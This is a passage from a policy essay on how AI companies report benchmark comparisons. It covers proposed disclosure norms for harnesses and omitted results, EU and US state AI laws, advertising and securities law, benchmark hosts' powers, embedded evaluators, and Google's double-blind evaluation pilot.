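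OpenAI may have published part of the missing information, a rough like-for-like score for its own model, and then removed it. On launch day, a commenter in an online discussion quoted OpenAI's post as estimating that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the same harness as Astra. The estimate isn't in the footnote in a later copy of the post, so if the quotation is accurate, OpenAI took it out.

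Some cells would be expensive or impossible for OpenAI to fill. It can't run Opus 5 on the semi-private games, but it could compare Opus 5 using Anthropic's memory features with Astra using OpenAI's on the 25 public games. ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones and expects lower scores on them, although Sol did better on the public set. So OpenAI couldn't use the public scores to fill the semi-private rows.

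The norm would still leave two gaps. OpenAI had no advance list of benchmarks, so readers can't tell whether it would have included the row if Astra had done badly. ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries from one move to the next, so outsiders can't fully examine how Astra got the higher score.

The row also needs a date. By 17 November, ARC Prize listed scores of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. Someone who found OpenAI's September table in late November would see OpenAI far ahead, even though models from all three companies had by then scored above 97%.

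### Would companies just tick the boxes?

Reuel and colleagues argue against strict checklists. They think forms burden the people who fill them in, repeat work already done for other documents and produce records that nobody can compare. They also note that developers haven't widely adopted such forms. Their format therefore has no compulsory fields, grades or pass marks. It collects what is already public and shows readers what is missing.

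There is evidence for their worry. In the 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues examined, many developers had written something about safety, bias or limitations, but few had gone into depth. A developer that must fill in a "limitations" section can do so with a useless statement that the model sometimes makes mistakes. Scores can make this worse, because a company might work on the items that earn the most points and neglect the rest, as Mamirov and colleagues concede. They expect their graders to notice superficial text and comparisons between companies to expose the worst cases. But the graders are language models that judge whether a text looks detailed, and a company could write text to pass that test.

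Companies can leave voluntary fields empty. The developers' entries in the database contained none of the basic settings, and nobody had linked to a plan published in advance. Some of these gaps may be due to the database itself, but they don't suggest that companies will volunteer the information if given a place to put it.

A reporting norm can best prevent empty answers by asking for facts that someone else can contradict. Nobody can disprove "We evaluate our models responsibly", but Anthropic can check "Copied from Anthropic, maximum effort, one attempt" and has good reason to. Most of the norm consists of short entries of this second kind. The exceptions are the reasons for blank cells and the list of withheld facts, where a company could write the same word every time. Even then, a reader who sees "not tested" 83 times in one table learns the company's stated reason for the missing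 results, which 83 dashes wouldn't give.

Reporting the answers separately, without a total score, would also help. A total lets a company hide a bad omission behind many easy points, as the example of the model that scored 81 points with no information on its architecture or data showed. With separate answers, someone who cares about agents can look at the answer on the harness and ignore the one on parameter count.

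The norm doesn't need a new document, which addresses another objection, that AI already has too many reporting standards. Mamirov and colleagues blame competing formats for part of the present confusion, and Reuel and colleagues doubt that one more standard in isolation would solve it. Companies would put the information in the comparison table and the notes below it, which they already publish. If they also released it as a file, the existing database could read it. A volunteer who shares a small model on Hugging Face without a comparison table would have nothing extra to do.

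Nobody has yet shown that such rules help readers. An experiment like the one Liang and colleagues ran with model cards could test this, but it should measure understanding instead of downloads. Researchers could show the original ARC-AGI-3 row to one group of buyers or journalists and the corrected row to another, then ask both groups how far Astra is ahead of Opus 5 and how sure they are. If the two groups gave the same answers, the longer footnote wouldn't be worth adding.

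## Which disclosure rules can be enforced, and by whom?

The disclosure norm proposed above is voluntary. But the European Union's AI Act and newer laws in three American states require AI companies to disclose some facts about their models. These laws deal mostly with severe dangers, and none requires a comparison table or sets rules for one. Advertising law fits such tables better.

| Law | Start | Who has to comply | What the public gets | What only officials get | Maximum fine |
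|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | a summary of the training data | size, training compute and test results, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | a safety framework and a report on each new model | serious incidents and risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
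| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | as in California | as in California | as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | as in California | as in California, plus a redacted audit report | as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What European officials can ask for

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists the training and testing process, evaluation results, architecture and number of parameters among the documentation's contents. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) adds training compute and energy use. For models with "systemic risk", the company must also describe its evaluation strategies and results in detail. The Act presumes that a model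 has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

OpenAI withheld much of this information from its GPT-4 report. European officials can now demand it, but the public can't, because officials have to keep the documentation confidential. Most leading developers have signed the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which explains how to comply but only encourages them to consider publishing more.

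Companies that build products on somebody else's model get more information about it than the public does, but less than regulators do. The European Commission's *Annex XII* includes "the architecture and number of parameters" among the facts they should receive. But under the Code's Model Documentation Form, only the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, gets the exact count. Business customers get one of eight size ranges, the highest of which is "more than 1 trillion". Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be in the same range as a model ten times its size, so customers learn least about the size of the largest models.

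These customers also have a potentially more useful right to request further information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations for their own product. A company that signed the Code should normally provide it within 14 days. A customer could ask which harness and reasoning effort produced a score in the release table. The answer would cover only the provider's own model, and the customer might have to keep it confidential.

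The EU's AI Office has been able to punish violations of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, and the recent amendments known as the AI Omnibus didn't delay these powers. For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

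The AI Office doesn't seem eager to use its new powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, with fines for cases where talking isn't enough. The office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

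Even with enough staff, the AI Office would be poorly suited to policing comparison tables. It might learn from a company's documentation that it ran 20 tests and published the best eight. But under the Code, the Office may request only what is strictly necessary for its tasks under the AI Act, and checking advertisements isn't obviously one of them. It would also have to keep what it found confidential.

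### Safety reports in three American states

The three state laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one and could leave out strong models. At about 6.2 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, Kimi K3 would pass the European threshold after 16 trillion tokens of training and the American one after 160 trillion. Outsiders often can't check whether a closed model is covered, because that depends on its training compute, which the company may withhold.

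In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, lists seven basic items the report must include, among them the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The report doesn't have to include benchmark scores for ordinary abilities, comparisons with rival models, the parameter count or training data.

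The law settles some of the arguments about late safety cards. A developer deploys a model when it makes it available to outsiders for use, so calling the release a preview wouldn't change when the report is due. SpaceXAI's six-day delay with the Grok 4.5 card would have broken the law only if the model was above the compute threshold and the company hadn't published the required information elsewhere by launch day. The public report requirement doesn't cover internal use, but large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of its risks.

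California leaves companies some freedom to decide which updates need a report. A large developer must explain in its own safety framework how it determines that a model is "substantially modified", so OpenAI could argue that a Pro version is the same model with more computation, as it has in its system cards.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it and, for large developers, whether they follow their framework. The rule clearly covers neither OpenAI's claim that Astra is the world's most intelligent model nor the ARC-AGI-3 row. It could cover a benchmark score that a company used as evidence of safety. For example, if a company knowingly used an inadequate harness to test whether its model could plan a biological attack, then announced that the model had failed, the announcement might well be a misleading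 statement about catastrophic risk.

The state would still have to overcome an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception before passing the bill and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies just to large developers. A frontier developer with less revenue still has to publish the short report and avoid misleading statements, but the law sets no fine for failing to do either.

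New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same reporting requirement, the same rule on false statements and the same exception for good faith. It rules out private lawsuits. Unlike California, New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules, and the office may consider further publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could probably require error bars and test conditions for safety evaluations, but a rule on how to compare coding scores would be harder to justify under a law about catastrophic risk.

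The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest on verification. From 2028, it requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied, including with the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions, and a summary. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

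Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Mamirov and colleagues wanted the same for benchmark scores, but the Illinois rule covers only the summaries about catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

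New York may also require audits. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced on 29 July, would require an outside auditor to check each year whether a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk are consistent with the auditor's findings. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited auditors, which would make it harder to pick a lenient one.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws a de facto national standard because the big developers operate in all three states. That standard depends on the federal government not overriding the state laws. Jones Walker notes that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Governor Hochul first signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress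 could override one, and California's SB 53 explicitly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

### How advertising law treats "tests show"

Regulators and courts have worked out how to judge advertising claims based on test results, because companies made such claims about painkillers and motor oil long before anyone sold a language model.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Its 1984 policy statement on substantiation sets a stricter rule for advertisements that cite evidence. A company that claims "tests show" something must have at least those tests, and they must support the claim. The FTC first considers what a reasonable customer would take the whole advertisement to state or imply, and whether this would matter to the customer's decision.

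A comparison table is a numerical form of a "tests show" claim. OpenAI had a test result for each score in the ARC-AGI-3 row. But if customers take the row to mean that Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by almost 70 points in the same test, OpenAI had no evidence for that claim, because Astra's lead with the standard harness was 32.5 points. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote. But the FTC generally doesn't think fine print corrects a misleading main message, and OpenAI didn't state in the footnote that Claude Opus 5's score came from a different harness.

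The FTC's enforcement powers are limited. Its first case against a company usually ends with an order to stop making the disputed claim, and the company faces large fines only if it violates that order. By then, a new model would probably have replaced the advertised one.

Competitors can go to court themselves under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The company that sues ordinarily has to prove that its rival's statement was false. But if the advertisement relies on tests, the company can also win by showing that the tests were unreliable or didn't establish the claim. A federal appeals court applied this rule in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a dispute over how fast motor oil protects an engine. Anthropic could therefore argue that two runs with different harnesses can't establish how much better Astra is than Opus 5, without having to prove the actual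 difference.

Customers can't sue under the Lanham Act, and Anthropic would face several obstacles if it did. Courts usually want evidence, often from a survey, that an accurate but misleading statement deceived a substantial share of customers. Anthropic would also have to show that the difference between a 70-point lead and a 32.5-point lead mattered to buyers and was likely to hurt its sales or reputation. A buyer impressed by the larger lead might have been just as impressed by the smaller one. The lawsuit could also give OpenAI's lawyers access to Anthropic's test records, and they might find similar faults in Anthropic's own tables.

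Some claims are too vague to support such a lawsuit. American courts call them puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable customer treats as fact. "The world's most intelligent model" is probably puffery, although OpenAI's table beneath it could make it look like a summary of the evidence. "The best model for software engineering to date" is closer to a factual claim, because readers can compare it with the coding rows. A claim to have the highest score on a named benchmark is certainly factual.

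Leaving out a stronger rival is the hardest omission to challenge under American law, because an advertiser has no general duty to mention a better product. Google's table for Gemini 4 Neon would be legally misleading only if customers took the phrase "Frontier performance" and the choice of rivals to mean that no model did better.

### The European rule on comparative advertising

European law is stricter. Directive 2006/114/EC covers any advertising that identifies a competitor or its products, and most comparison tables name them. The comparison must not mislead, must cover products that meet the same needs or serve the same purpose, and must objectively compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. Courts or authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser doesn't provide it.

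The requirements that matter most for AI are that a comparison be verifiable and representative. Readers can't verify a score on a benchmark that only the company can run, such as OpenAI's test of safe computer use. A court might accept a benchmark with private questions if an independent tester had run it, because somebody other than the advertiser could then confirm the result. A table of the best eight results out of 20 isn't representative, even if all eight are accurate.

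In *Carrefour v ITM* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered an advertisement in which a supermarket chain compared prices in its own large shops with prices in a rival's smaller ones. Large shops tend to be cheaper, so the comparison could mislead customers. The court held that the advertiser must clearly disclose the difference in the advertisement itself. By the same reasoning, a company that gives its own model a better harness should say so beside the scores, since a separate methodology page might not be enough.

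The directive leaves enforcement to the member states, so procedures and penalties differ by country. It is also uncertain how a court would apply "representative" to benchmarks. But a competitor challenging a benchmark table has a better argument in Europe than in the United States, because the directive's conditions cover the choice of results as well as their accuracy.

### Cases about performance claims

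The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already acted against companies that exaggerated how well their AI worked. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC the images came from about 100,000 people. In April 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although an independent test found it was 53% accurate on general text. Both companies accepted orders that require evidence for such claims.

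A Texas case from September 2024 is the most useful precedent for benchmark tables. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's Attorney General thought this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to define any such metric it advertised and explain how it calculated the figure. This requirement is close to the proposed norm's rule on test conditions, and the Attorney General secured it under an ordinary consumer protection law.

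The defendants in these cases were far smaller than OpenAI or Google, and the disputes were about single claims rather than tables of rival models. A closer parallel is a lawsuit in which buyers accused Intel of manipulating benchmarks to make its Pentium 4 processor look better than a competitor's. Intel denied the allegation but agreed in 2014 to pay each eligible buyer $15. By then, the computers were more than ten years old. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a lawsuit that took this long would not help the customers who read a comparison table.

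### Misleading investors

Investors can also sue under US securities law, which forbids materially false statements in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b), the main antifraud rule for misleading statements, but can sue if an omission makes something the company did say misleading. Investors therefore can't use this rule to sue a company just for never publishing its parameter count, but they may be able to sue if it tells them it leads the industry while showing only the tests that support this.

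Such a case is hard to prove because investors have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, that they relied on it and that it caused their loss. OpenAI's changes to the Astra table on launch day look like haste, which isn't enough to show knowledge or recklessness. Yann LeCun's later admission that Meta had "fudged" the Llama 4 results is the sort of evidence a plaintiff would want. But Meta had called the ranked version experimental, and its share price probably depends far more on its advertising business than on one leaderboard. Investors would have a stronger case against a start-up that raised money mainly on its benchmark scores.

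The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these laws, has pursued false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. These cases were simpler than a dispute over harnesses would be, because a regulator could establish fairly easily that the firms weren't doing what they had advertised.

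### Benchmark hosts and buyers

The organisation that runs a benchmark can act much faster than a court. ARC Prize keeps its semi-private games to itself, so no company can produce an official score without it. Arena can remove the score of a model that differs from the released version. But these organisations control only their own leaderboards. OpenAI mixed harnesses in its own table even though ARC Prize's labels were correct.

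Hosts of older computing benchmarks have more power over advertisements. In 2009 the Transaction Processing Performance Council, an industry group that tests database systems, fined Oracle $10,000 and made it withdraw an advertisement that claimed a faster result than IBM's before Oracle had submitted the result for the required audit. In 2024, another industry group, SPEC, marked more than 2,600 results for Intel processors as invalid because Intel's software contained an optimisation for one test. The fine was trivial for Oracle, but a public ruling from a benchmark's host is embarrassing and hard to dismiss.

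These groups have such powers because the companies joined them and accepted rules on how to quote results. An AI benchmark host could impose similar terms before testing a model. ARC Prize could require companies that advertise an official score to name the harness beside it, and refuse to test a company's next model early if the company doesn't comply. This would work only for benchmarks that companies can't run without the host, because anyone can run a public test such as GPQA Diamond and publish the result. Companies can also choose which benchmarks to report, so a strict host might lose them to a more lenient one.

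Scientific conferences have less influence. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires researchers to complete a checklist that covers error bars and computing resources, although they may answer "no" and explain why. A company that announces its model in a blog post instead of submitting a paper doesn't have to complete the checklist.

Large buyers could do more through their contracts. A bank or government department spending millions on a model can specify the benchmark, the harness and the minimum score, then demand its money back if the model falls short. This doesn't require a new law, but it would protect only that buyer, and small customers who accept standard terms couldn't negotiate the same protection.

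### Evaluators inside the companies

Two leading developers have recently given outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of the nonprofit METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

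Evaluators with this kind of access could find out how many results a company left out of its table, which outsiders can't do. The company would have to agree to let them see its ordinary benchmark results as well as its safety tests. Delays would also do more damage here than in safety research, because a report published a month later would correct the table after most people had stopped looking at it.

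Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, and no law described here requires them to continue. Illinois's audits will be compulsory, but the auditors will check a narrower set of claims.

### Google's double-blind test

An outside test of a closed model normally requires one side to trust the other. The company could read any questions the tester sends to its servers and train the next model on them, while someone could steal or copy the model's weights if the company hands them over. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an experiment at Google that avoids both risks. Its partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

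The test takes place in a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud. The hardware encrypts everything inside the environment or isolates it from outside access, including by the cloud's operator, and issues a cryptographic certificate identifying the exact software running there. After both sides check the certificate, the company supplies the weights and the tester supplies the questions. This setup prevents Google from seeing the questions and the tester from seeing the weights.

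Double-blind testing is a good way to keep test questions from leaking. A tester could use the same private questions for years without giving them to any developer, and companies could no longer refuse a test by saying it would expose their weights. Isaac and colleagues point out that contractual promises not to record the questions have long been used to prevent such leaks. The new method replaces some of the trust those promises require with a technical check. Testers still have to trust the hardware and the certificate, and in this pilot Google supplied the cloud service as well as the model.

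The pilot covered one Gemini Flash Lite model, from Google's cheapest range, so it doesn't compare rival companies' models or show that the method is practical for a flagship. A fair table would require several companies to submit their models to the same questions, with the same harness and effort settings, and to agree beforehand that the tester could publish all the scores. Encryption doesn't ensure such an agreement, and without one a company could run the test secretly and announce only the good results.

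A tester also needs to confirm that the sealed model is the one customers use. The EU's documentation form suggests a way to do this, since it asks companies to record evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash (a short code that changes if the file changes). The tester could compare the sealed model's hash with the one in the company's records. That check would have caught a customised version like Meta's, provided the company was honest about which file it was serving.

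### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Companies object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The state laws let them redact secrets if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. In Illinois, an auditor can check the unredacted version. This seems a fair compromise for training methods and security measures. The objection hardly applies to a comparison table, because the source of a rival's score and the number of attempts aren't valuable secrets. The settings of a company's own harness might be, but the company could still state that it used a different harness for its own model than for the others.

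Another objection is that requiring companies to make statements violates their right to free speech under the US Constitution. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising, but less so of laws that make a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional because they made social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. xAI raised free speech and trade secret objections when it sued California in December 2025 over a separate law on publishing summaries of training data.

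A law requiring developers to mark a score as "copied from Anthropic" would probably survive such a challenge, because the label states a plain fact about a product claim. A law requiring them to include particular competitors, or to state that a comparison is unfair, would be more likely to fail. The proposed norm's rule on competitors therefore works better as a condition set by benchmark hosts or buyers than as a law.

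Small developers might be unable to afford the paperwork. Legislators have mostly dealt with this through exemptions. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. An exemption based on size makes less sense for misleading comparisons, since a small company can mislead its customers as badly as a large one. Advertising law has no general exemption for small companies and has been enforced against one, Workado.

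Penalties for false statements could also lead companies to publish less. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that penalizing false statements about catastrophic risk does more good than harm if companies have to make sufficiently detailed statements anyway. SB 53 requires large developers to report on catastrophic risk, so they can't avoid the penalty by keeping quiet. They have no such duty to publish comparison tables. If lawsuits over these tables became common, a cautious company might compare its new model only with its own predecessor, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5, and customers would know even less about how rival models compare.

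Finally, a law could lock in a bad reporting format. If legislators had required every developer in 2025 to report SWE-bench Verified, companies would still have to publish it now, long after OpenAI abandoned the test as faulty. State lawmakers saw a similar problem with their own definitions. California's Department of Technology must review each year whether terms such as "frontier model" are up to date, and New York's new office can change detailed requirements without waiting for the legislature. A law on comparisons could avoid naming any benchmark and require only that a company state where each score came from and how the test was run, information that would have been as useful for GPT-4 in 2023 as it is for Astra.
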